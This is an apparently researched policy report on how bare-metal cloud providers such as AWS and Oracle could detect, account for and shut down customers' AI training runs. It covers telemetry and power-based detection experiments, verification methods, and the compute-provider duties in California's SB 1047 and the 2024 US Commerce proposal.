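AWS says Nitro has no mechanism for anyone, including its own employees, to log in to a server, read its memory or reach data in encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a server use a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none of them returns customer data. AWS acknowledges that, as a result, its engineers sometimes cannot diagnose a subtle fault on the machine where it occurs. They then work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the fault on special test hardware.

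These restrictions also apply to Nitro's virtual machines. The Nitro hypervisor has no interactive access and no network connection of its own, so AWS staff cannot use it to look inside a customer's system. If Nitro works as AWS describes, its virtual machines offer much of the same protection as bare metal, so secrecy is a weaker reason to choose bare metal.

NCC Group, a security consultancy, has examined that proviso. In its report, it assessed AWS's claims about Nitro one by one, including the claim that no employee can put code directly onto a server. This is better evidence than a company's own description, but NCC Group reviewed the design, so its report cannot establish that each of AWS's servers matches that design today. A regulator who wanted continuing assurance would need regular inspections or access to the logs AWS keeps of its staff's commands.

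Oracle's *CISO Perspectives* makes a broader and less detailed claim, promising customers full isolation from Oracle's staff as well as from other customers. This is plausible for the server's memory, because a bare-metal server runs no Oracle software. It is less plausible for network traffic, because the cloud control computer runs Oracle's code and inspects packets as part of its work.

The most important consequence for a regulator is that the provider may truthfully answer a lawful demand by saying that it has nothing to hand over. AWS says the design protects customers' data from "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". On its page *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, about the US law on government demands for data that American companies hold abroad, AWS says it can respond to such demands only where it has the technical ability. A new legal power to demand records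 would not give AWS that ability. A lawmaker who wanted AWS to know what its customers run would have to require a different design, and customers with ordinary reasons for secrecy, such as banks and hospitals, would lose protection along with the AI labs.

### What the contracts allow

Both companies' standard contracts allow them to act against a customer on fairly broad grounds. Under the agreement that AWS last updated in June 2026, AWS may suspend "any portion or all" of its services immediately on giving notice. To do so, it must reasonably determine that the customer has materially breached the agreement, has failed to pay or is insolvent, or that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS or anyone else to legal liability. An AI agent attacking other companies' systems from rented servers would clearly be grounds for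 suspension. Suspending a training run only because a regulator considered it dangerous would be harder to justify, unless the run broke a law.

AWS may also terminate the agreement at once to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". But it promises to disclose customer content, or give access to it, only where the law or a binding order requires it. A government could therefore find it easier to get a lab's account closed than to find out what the lab was running.

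The service terms set out a gentler procedure for content that AWS reasonably believes breaks the law or the agreement. AWS notifies the customer, waits two business days, and then removes the content or, to the extent it cannot, suspends the service. It can skip the wait if the content is illegal or threatens the service, or if a government orders or requests removal. AWS cannot delete a single program from a running bare-metal server, so it would have to suspend the machine.

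Oracle's standard terms are similar. Under a 2023 version for customers who contract with its Bahamas company, Oracle may suspend access if it believes that its services face a significant threat, or that the customer is using them for an illegal act, has broken the acceptable-use policy or has supplied false account details. Where a service has the "operational capability", Oracle promises to make reasonable efforts to suspend only the part that caused the problem. This helps the customer, but the smallest unit of bare-metal computing power that Oracle can suspend is a server.

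Under the same agreement, Oracle continuously monitors its services for illegal acts and violations of its policy, but it does not monitor software that customers bring. On a bare-metal server, that is nearly all the software. Oracle might notice an attack on another company from the traffic, but it would probably learn about a forbidden training run from a regulator, a whistleblower or the customer.

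Suspension may also interrupt a training run without ending it. Oracle promises to make the customer's content available throughout a suspension, and after an ordinary termination AWS gives customers who have paid their bills 30 days to retrieve their content. A lab with a recent checkpoint could move it to another provider and continue training. A regulator that wanted to stop the training would therefore have to issue its order to the lab, or to every provider the lab could use.

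These are standard terms, and AWS's service terms allow for the possibility that a customer has a different agreement. A lab that rents tens of thousands of chips has the bargaining power to ask for narrower grounds for suspension or a longer warning. Finding out whether a provider could lawfully cut off such a lab requires reading the contract between them.

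## Experiments in recognising AI training from outside the machine

AWS and Oracle know how many bare-metal servers a customer has rented, how much power the servers draw and how much traffic they exchange, but neither company has the customer's scheduler records. Researchers have tested how much a provider could infer without those records. Their programs can usually tell training from other work when nobody disguises it. However, the largest experiments read the chips' sensors through the server's operating system, which a bare-metal customer controls. Researchers have tried methods that avoid the operating system only on individual chips or in simulations.

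### What providers already hold

Heim and colleagues sorted the technical data that might reach a provider into four kinds, ranging from the invoice to the customer's code. They relied on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table gives their judgement of each kind and also shows whether a bare-metal provider can get the data without software on the server.

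| Kind of data | Examples | Available without software on the server? | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, from invoices | Very hard for the customer to falsify |
| Cluster-level | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, from meters and network switches | Customer can alter it at some cost |
| Node-level | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Mostly no | Customer can alter it at some cost |
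| Workload-level | Code, training data, settings | No | Depends on what the customer agrees to show |

With bare metal, the provider mainly loses node-level data. Heim and colleagues expect a chip's cores to be steadily busy during training and less so during inference. Counters inside the chip, which are also hard to read on bare metal, can show which number formats a job uses. Low-precision formats are common in AI but unusual in scientific computing.

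Even with all these readings, they judged that without seeing the customer's code or data, a provider could not check details such as which data a model learned from, how its designers structured it or whether they ran a required safety test. Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A server training a model on DNA may draw the same power as one training a model on novels, so a provider could not tell from its meters whether those requirements applied.

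Heim and colleagues therefore give providers the narrower task of recognising large-scale training and inference. A provider would begin with the few customers whose clusters are big enough to train a leading model. It would ask each customer what they planned to run, compare the answer with the readings, and investigate if the two disagreed or the readings were unclear. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet.

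### Estimating compute from an invoice

To account for compute, a provider can start from the invoice and multiply the number of chips, peak speed per chip, time and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a chip achieves.

Suppose a lab rents 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at peak speed the cluster could perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Actual training is much slower than peak speed, and at 35 per cent utilisation the total would be 4.3 × 10²⁵.

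Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The lab's invoice shows only that it could have crossed that threshold. To cross it within the 90 days, the lab would have had to use every chip for one training run at 81 per cent of peak speed. At 35 per cent, the run would have taken about 209 days.

Monitoring on the Solar Open cluster showed GPU utilisation above 99 per cent, but such readings generally measure how much of the time a chip is doing something. A chip can be busy all the time and still perform only a third of the arithmetic it is capable of, because it often waits for data from memory. A provider that put 99 per cent into the formula would overstate the lab's training almost threefold.

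The assumptions also affect which customers a regulator examines. Heim and colleagues estimate that a lab would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. The formula above gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations for that many chips, so about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator that examined only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some that could cross the threshold.

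An invoice also combines all of a customer's jobs. If the lab used 60 per cent of its chips for training and the rest for a chatbot and safety tests, the training run would account for only 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The provider can't see that split, or any chips the lab rents from other providers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers exchange information in a way that protects customers' secrets, though they note this could raise antitrust problems.

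### Early experiments on an academic cluster

Much of Heim and colleagues' evidence that classification could work came from a research cluster at MIT. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published sensor recordings from 3,430 jobs in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* and invited others to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was running. They wanted to help computing centres use their machines efficiently and had no regulatory purpose.

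Each recording held about 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power draw. The best of the team's own programs identified the network correctly in 93 per cent of recordings from the middle of a job. For recordings from the first minute, the best score was 83 per cent, possibly because the early steps, such as loading data, are much the same for every network. In the Solar Open project, loading took a median of 31 minutes, so a provider might have to wait a while before it could learn much from its readings.

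Weiss and colleagues reached 95 per cent on the MIT data in 2022 when distinguishing ten families of network, according to Heim and colleagues. The labelled jobs were all training jobs, so neither result measures how well a program can tell training from inference, which is the task a regulator would set. Telling one kind of model from another does matter for some rules, such as the US remote-access rule of November 2026, which has an exemption for recommender systems.

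Heim and colleagues give three reasons for caution. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a cloud company's customers would use. The experiments covered few types and sizes of machine. And an error rate of 5 per cent may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The MIT cluster was also small and old by the standards of leading labs. Each of its GPU servers had two V100 chips, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, and the language models in the data were BERT and a smaller version of it. Many jobs produced several recordings, one for each GPU, so the test set may have contained near-copies of recordings used to train the classifiers. Frontier training could be easier to recognise in one respect, because it keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks. But the MIT data contained nothing like it,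 and labs keep changing their training methods, which changes the patterns a classifier has to recognise.

### Reading the chip's own sensors

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) take up the regulator's question of whether a given GPU is training a model. They ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. The workloads included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Some of the training jobs involved language models with up to 70 billion parameters, on servers with up to eight GPUs.

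Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second from NVIDIA's standard monitoring software, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and the traffic in and out of the chip. None of these readings contains any of the customer's code or data. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to label each window. They tested it only on runs it had not been trained on, keeping all the windows from each run together.

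The program labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others as training. When it learned from eight GPU models and was tested on undisguised workloads on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99 per cent, so a regulator might not need a new classifier for every chip. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads, which were of a type not included in the data it learned from.

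When training is rare, a false alarm rate of 3.1 per cent can still make most flags wrong. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs once each, of which 10 are training runs. The program would flag all or nearly all of the 10, along with about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags would be wrong. The provider could check each flagged job repeatedly, which helps if the errors are random but not if a particular kind of inference always resembles training. Rahman and Tajdari note that the program's user can also adjust its threshold. A regulator might accept more false alarms to catch every training run, while a provider would probably prefer to avoid falsely accusing its customers.

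Training should be recognisable for a physical reason. Inference passes data forwards through a model, while training also passes information backwards to work out how to change the model. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given text uses about three times as much energy as inference on it. A provider can't apply that ratio directly because it doesn't know how much text its customer has processed. The classifier also uses patterns in power and memory use over time.

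A bare-metal provider has difficulty getting readings it can trust. Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud customer who controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system, roughly like a customer on CoreWeave's managed servers. A bare-metal customer also controls the operating system, so it resembles their harder case, in which the suspect runs the whole software stack. They say the method then needs protection built into the hardware. The monitor must read the sensors by a route nobody can tamper with, sign the readings before sending them, and prove that its own software is unaltered.

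A cooperative customer could run the monitoring software voluntarily, and the provider could compare the reported power draw with readings from its own meters. Rahman and Tajdari made a similar comparison for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, checking the GPU's readings against a smart plug at the wall. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the case where the customer does not cooperate. It looks for signs of training in timing and memory behaviour that remain useful when neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted.

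### Measuring power from outside

Power meters need no software on the server, and training and inference use power differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training runs thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. A site's power draw can also drop from nearly full to 20 or 25 per cent within seconds and recover just as fast. Power draw during inference varies irregularly. The difference affects how many servers a provider can fit into a building. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the power supply spare at its peaks, compared with about 21 per cent for inference.

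The cable that powers the chip is the closest a provider can get without entering the operating system. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around a GPU's power cables and took ten million readings a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham report in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that Gargiulo and Kulp separated training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses similar measurements from an H200 chip to check what a customer has declared, which suits the process that Heim and colleagues propose.

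A provider owns its servers and could install such probes. Customers would have good reason to object, because detailed electrical measurements can reveal more than the type of job. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment that recovered a neural network's layout from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A provider that measured its leased chips this closely would hold clues to its customers' model designs and would have to protect that data.

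Kimpson and colleagues tested a less intrusive arrangement, with a single meter on a whole data centre's power supply. In each training step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, and this cycle repeats about once a second. Since all the chips do this together, the site's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

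The beat isn't perfectly steady, because a slow server or a hot chip can delay every other chip in the run. To follow it, Kimpson and colleagues used a method from submarine detection and gravitational-wave searches. They divided five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measured how far each frequency stood out from the others in its frame. A program then searched for the highest-scoring path through the frames, allowing the frequency to drift. It scored each path by adding up these measurements, subtracting one point for every sixteenth of a hertz the frequency moved between neighbouring frames, and dividing the result by the number of frames. A high score means that one beat persisted throughout the five minutes.

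They compared simulated sites where the main job was training with sites where it was inference, using 200 recordings of each. When the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 per cent of the training runs, with false alarms on 1 per cent of the inference recordings. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of runs whose frequency was perfectly steady, but only 23 per cent of runs whose frequency drifted by a typical 0.4 hertz. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Solar Open's monitoring took one every 30 seconds, so a provider with similar equipment would need faster meters.

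One false alarm in every 100 recordings produces about three a day at a site where no training is taking place. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the rate by combining the evidence from a whole day, which produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The strongest attempt to hide training escaped detection on 13 per cent of days and, in small-scale tests, required 93 per cent more compute.

These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre. The training half of the model is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Some kinds of inference, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, also use power in a regular pattern and could set off a false alarm. Real sites may have batteries that smooth out swings in power use to protect the electricity grid. At those sites,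 the meter would have to sit between the batteries and the chips.

Detecting the beat doesn't reveal the size of the run either. If a site may legally run small training jobs, an observer can't tell from the meter alone whether the beat comes from one of those or from a forbidden one. Total energy use doesn't help much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), by the same three researchers, found that it sets only a weak limit on how much an uncooperative operator could have computed.

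A bare-metal provider is better placed than the outside inspector Kimpson and colleagues had in mind. It owns the building, so the customer can't interfere with the meters, and it knows which racks each customer rents. It could also measure each rack separately. If 600 of a lab's 1,000 servers rose and fell in power together while the rest did not, the provider might be able to identify the servers running the training. It could then stop that run without the scheduler's records, at least until the lab moved it to other servers. Kimpson and colleagues modelled only one meter for the whole site, so this is a conjecture.

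### How feasible the methods are

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate dozens of ways for one government to check another's AI work. A "high" rating means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means it is technically very difficult or politically close to impossible.

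The times in the table cover designing and introducing a method, and assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. The last column is not theirs and applies to a bare-metal provider that runs both the building and the network.

| Method | Rating | Time needed | Could a bare-metal provider do it alone? |
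|---|---|---|---|
| Telling training from inference by power draw | Medium | Under 1 year | Yes |
| Telling them apart by chip utilisation | Medium | Under 1 year | No |
| Judging a job by the number of chips it uses | Low | Under 1 year | Only for the customer's whole account |
| Comparing readings with a recorded baseline | High | Under 2 years | No, the customer must first show its code |
| Limiting network speed between groups of chips | High | 1 to 2 years | Yes |
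| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year | Only as an upper limit |
| Re-running parts of a job | Medium | 1 to 5 years | No |
| Running jobs in sealed, verifiable environments | Medium | 1 to 4 years | No |
| Inspectors reading the code | Medium | 1 to 2 years | No |

Scher and Thiergart assume that a determined government controls everything in the data centre. This assumption explains some of the lower ratings. They consider the number of chips a poor guide to whether AI training is taking place, because a single authority decides how all the work is arranged. For a commercial provider with thousands of unrelated customers, the number of chips is a useful first filter, and Heim and colleagues use it that way.

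In the baseline method, an inspector reads the customer's code once and records the chips' power draw and other readings while they run an approved job. From then on, the inspector monitors only the readings, and asks to see the code again if the readings change markedly. The classifier learns from the customer's own machines and software, which avoids a weakness of the MIT experiments. A lab that updates its software every week might find the repeated inspections burdensome.

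A provider can prevent large training runs without having to recognise them by limiting network speed. These runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, while a chatbot can answer users with a few dozen or a few hundred. The provider could divide a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. On most bare-metal clusters the provider controls the network, so it could set this up for a customer who said it wanted only inference, and the customer could still choose its own operating system and scheduler.

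The same measure could help a regulator that wanted to stop a lab's training but not its chatbot. If the provider slowed the connections between groups throughout the lab's cluster, it would cripple the training run without needing to know which servers the run was using. Chatbots and safety tests that fit within one group would keep running. Any other large job would slow down too, and so might services that handle images or video, which move more data than text. Scher and Thiergart also warn that training methods are becoming less dependent on fast connections, so a limit that works now may have to become stricter.

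### Proving what ran

The remaining methods let an outsider check a job's details, but all need the customer's help. In one, the customer keeps a full record of a training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints, and a verifier repeats a short stretch of the training from one checkpoint to confirm that it reaches the next. The record contains nearly everything a lab wants to keep secret, so the verifier would have to work in a data centre that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart think that building one could take up to six years.

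Confidential computing might let a customer prove facts about a job without handing over such a record. It is a set of features in some processors and AI chips, including the H100, that keep code and data secret while a program is using them. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Cloud companies sell it as a way for customers to hide their work from the provider, which then learns less about their code and data but can still measure the power draw.

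The protected area can also produce evidence of what a customer ran. The chip computes a hash, a short string that identifies the code and model the customer has loaded, and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. A regulator can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a program it has already examined. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the regulator knows that this program ran on a genuine chip, without seeing the customer's data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a lab could use such a system to show that it ran a particular safety evaluation and what the result was, or that it did not train on a particular dataset.

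In 2024 these methods were still mostly at the research stage. Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated them in commercial use, and that proofs about training were less developed than proofs about finished models. Scher and Thiergart noted that NVIDIA's version for the H100 worked on only one GPU at a time, and that NVIDIA had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks.

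Physical attacks may matter less when the chips are rented. Extracting a chip's secret key would probably require physical access to the chip, which a cloud customer normally lacks. The provider has access but usually has less reason to forge evidence for a customer, unless the two are the same company or have close financial ties.

A proof that one job ran doesn't rule out others, so a regulator would need to combine it with compute accounting. The lab with 16,000 H100s could have performed at most 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If it proved that the chips had spent 19 per cent of their time on a chatbot, the remaining time would be too short to reach 10²⁶ operations, even at peak speed. The lab would not have to reveal anything about its other jobs.

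The proof would have to cover all of that time and show that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart point out that this is hard to establish, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A lab might declare a training run of 10²⁵ operations for which its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a verifier would need to know whether the extra operations were ordinary repetition or a second job.

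## California's SB 1047 and the 2024 US proposal on cloud customers

In 2024, California's legislature and the US Department of Commerce each tried to place legal duties on companies that rent out computing power for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill, SB 1047, in September. The Commerce proposal lost the legal basis for its AI provisions in January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had called for them. Both measures would have applied to bare metal regardless of who ran the scheduler. A bare-metal provider could have met most of the duties using account data or its control over the machines, but for those concerning training runs, it would have had to rely largely on what the customer chose to tell it.

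### Which clusters SB 1047 covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mainly regulated the developers of "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and models made by training a covered model further with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. A shorter section placed duties on anyone who operates a computing cluster.

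The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, are linked by data-centre connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. The connections could be indirect, so if one server connected to a second and the second to a third, all three belonged to the cluster.

The limit corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at peak speed. The bill did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so an operator who counted that way would reach the limit with about half as many chips. A cluster of 38,000 H100s, which is below both figures, could have produced a covered model by performing 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days, but its operator would have had no duties under this section. If the same 38,000 chips had belonged to a provider with 110,000 connected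 H100s, the duties would have applied, because the definition counts the operator's machines and not the customer's share.

Under SB 1047, an operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill set no time limit for reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which almost any cluster could reach eventually. A lab renting 16,000 H100s might take about seven months, and its provider would have had to guess whether the duties applied.

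The bill also did not define "operates." It presumably meant the company renting out the machines, regardless of who ran the scheduler, because the duties concerned customers. On a cluster like Solar Open's, where several companies shared the work, a court might have had to decide which one was the operator. A lab that owned its cluster and used it alone had no customer, so only the developer's duties would have applied to it.

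### What an operator would have had to do

SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to identify each customer, find out how it paid, and collect its email address and telephone number. A bare-metal provider needs most of this information to send an invoice. Operators could have accepted a company's contact details in place of an individual's. They would have had to keep records of what they did under these rules for seven years and give them to California's attorney general on request.

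Providers would also have had to keep the internet addresses from which customers reached or administered the machines, with the date and time of each access. A bare-metal provider can do this for its own control plane, where customers order and return servers. When a lab's engineers log in directly to the servers it leases, the lab's operating system records the login. The provider can see the address in its network traffic, but it may not be able to tell whether the address belongs to an engineer logging in or a member of the public using the lab's chatbot.

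The duty to ask about the customer's business purpose required only a question and an answer. Operators then had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, which they could do from the answer, the number of chips and the type of network the customer ordered. They could not confirm their assessment without seeing the job, but the bill did not require proof.

SB 1047 would have required a provider to repeat its checks before each use by a customer that repeatedly used enough computing power to train a covered model. When a lab reserves bare-metal servers for two years, the provider knows when the reservation begins but not when the lab starts another training run. Account data would have been enough if "use" meant a new rental, but if it meant a new training run, the provider would have needed the lab's scheduler records or advance notice.

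Finally, operators would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or operate models. A bare-metal provider already has this ability, because it can switch off the servers or cut their network connections. Since the duty covered every model under the customer's control, the provider would not have had to identify which servers were being used for training. If a lab had rented servers for a training run, a chatbot and safety tests, the simplest way to comply would have been to prepare to switch off all of them.

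A June 2024 California Assembly committee analysis described a power to shut down only the resources used to train an advanced model. The final text added the resources used to run models, which made the duty easier to meet on bare metal but increased the potential side effects. It required a developer shutting down its own model to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that relied on the model, but the section on operators had no such requirement.

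The section also did not specify when an operator must use its power, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an order. Developers would also have had to be able to shut down training and the models they controlled. A lab with its own scheduler could stop one job and leave the rest running, so the provider's power would have been most useful if the lab refused to act or had lost control of its systems.

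The penalties for operators were small. A first violation would have cost at most $50,000 and later ones at most $100,000 each, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. By comparison, OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave were worth $22.4 billion. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety would have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For most covered models, that maximum would have been over $10 million. The bill required yearly outside audits from 2026, but only for developers. The attorney general could have read an operator's records, but nobody had a routine duty to check them against what customers were running.

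### The Commerce Department's proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), in January 2024 to carry out orders from two presidents. President Donald Trump's January 2021 order told the department to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers had been renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers who train large AI models.

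The rules would have applied to American providers of infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice, including operating systems. The definition expressly includes "baremetal" servers. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, took it to exclude managed platforms, on which customers use the provider's software. If BSA (2024) was right, the proposal covered the products on which providers can see the least of their customers' work and left out some on which they can see the most.

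The 2024 US proposal would have required cloud providers to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. For foreign customers, providers would also have had to verify the identity of the account holder and of anyone who exercised substantial control over the account or owned at least 25 per cent of it. They would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The same checks would have applied to foreign resellers of the provider's services. Because these requirements concern the account, a bare-metal provider would have been in much the same position as any other.

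The AI provisions would also have required a provider to report, within 15 days, a transaction with a foreign customer that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates of the training. It would have described the customer's training practices (including the type of chip), how the customer protected its model from theft, and any security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed the customer's models or their code.

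A bare-metal provider knows the type of chip and can use the invoice to calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have run. It knows when the rental starts and ends, but the training run may be shorter. Even with full access to the customer's jobs, the provider would not learn of a theft from the customer's offices three years earlier, so only the customer could supply that part of the report.

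Much depended on the department's definition of knowledge, which included awareness that something was highly probable. Investigators could infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. In the proposal's examples, the reporting company learns about the training from its dealings with the customer, such as a contract with technical specifications or an investment that the customer will spend on computing power. A bare-metal provider whose customer never mentioned its plans would have had only the size of the order as evidence.

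The size of the order alone might have been enough to require a report, because the proposal covered transactions that "could" result in such training. The department had not set a threshold, and planned to publish the technical conditions later and update them as AI changed. If it had chosen 10²⁶ operations, 16,000 H100s rented to a foreign company for 90 days could have passed the threshold at peak speed. A cautious provider would then have reported the rental even if the customer only wanted to run a chatbot.

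The federal proposal's AI provisions would not have required a provider to stop a customer's training run. The Secretary of Commerce could have barred or restricted the accounts of foreign customers linked to cyberattacks, but providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, so this power would have been of little use in an emergency.

The Commerce Department's proposal had stronger means of checking compliance than California's bill. Providers would have had to describe the tools they used to detect training runs, certify their identity checks every year, and hand over their written procedures within ten days of a request. The department could also have assessed a provider's compliance and requested an audit. Civil penalties could have reached $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a wilful violation could have led to prison.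 With these powers, the department could have learned whether a provider followed its procedures, but not whether a customer had told the provider the truth.

The table applies the same test to the duties in both texts.

| Duty | Text | What a bare-metal provider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer and its source of payment | Both | Account data |
| Verify foreign owners | Commerce | Account data and documents from the customer |
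| Record the addresses used for access | Both | Account data, plus network records for logins to the servers |
| Assess whether the customer intends to train a large model | SB 1047 | Account data and the customer's word; the job itself to confirm it |
| Shut down the customer's resources | SB 1047 | Machine-level powers |
| Estimate the operations in a training run | Commerce | Account data for an upper limit; the job itself for a real figure |
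| Give the dates of a training run | Commerce | The customer's word, or the job itself |
| Describe the customer's security and past breaches | Commerce | The customer's word |

### What cloud companies said they could know

The department received 522 comments by the deadline of 29 April 2024, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and ten other trade groups wrote that providers "do not readily have access" to information such as customers' AI training or cybersecurity practices, and concluded that the reporting rules would not work in practice (CCIA, 2024). BSA referred to providers' "lack of technical ability" to distinguish between customers' uses of large amounts of computing power.

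These groups were lobbying against a cost to their members, but their claim about customers' training practices is accurate for bare metal. BSA's claim does not hold for the whole industry. CoreWeave can read the names and durations of jobs on its Self-Service clusters, and experiments suggest that a provider with chip readings could usually tell undisguised training from inference. A rule could reasonably have required more of a provider that runs the scheduler than of one that rents out bare servers.

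BSA nevertheless supported know-your-customer checks for the most capable models. It wanted a fixed threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, and thought customers should report their own training runs. That would suit bare metal, where the customer has the job records. But these customers are foreign, and the US government may have little power over a foreign company except through its American supplier.

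The largest providers' comments focused on cost and competition. AWS warned that the rule could push customers to foreign cloud companies and "less secure on-premises infrastructure" (Friedman, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, 2024). Microsoft objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, 2024). Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, partly shared the concern about competition. They supported the identity checks but advised the department to delay the AI provisions until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules.

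Some objections were legal. The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law from 1986, limits what cloud companies may disclose to the government about their customers. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, argued that the names, addresses and payment details in the AI reports were subscriber records that the government could obtain only through legal process, such as a subpoena. It also argued that continuously logging customers' internet addresses without a court order would be illegal surveillance.

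If SIIA was right, Congress would have had to change the law before the department could receive even the easiest part of a report. The objection concerns what a provider may disclose, so it would be just as strong if the provider ran the scheduler and could see everything. California's attorney general might have faced the same obstacle in requesting operators' records, since the federal law also binds states and SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

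### What became of the two attempts

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to CalMatters, and a year later signed a successor, SB 53. The new law kept the earlier bill's plan for a public computing cluster and set transparency standards for AI companies, according to the Economic Security Project. It dropped the duties on cluster operators. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's subject line as "large developers". New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates developers and places no duties on the companies that rent machines to them.

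After Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the identity checks still had a legal basis in the 2021 order. But the proposal had not been finalized as of March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Later federal rules on remote access to AI chips are export controls.

### The case for knowing the customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued for such duties before either text appeared. It started from a gap in US export controls. The government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

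They argued against a complete ban on such rentals, because renting gives the United States more control than selling. Once a chip has left the country, the government cannot recall it or see what it does. A provider can cut off a customer at any time and knows how much computing power the customer has rented. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* similarly concludes that control over how a customer uses the technology is possible in the cloud but not after a chip is sold.

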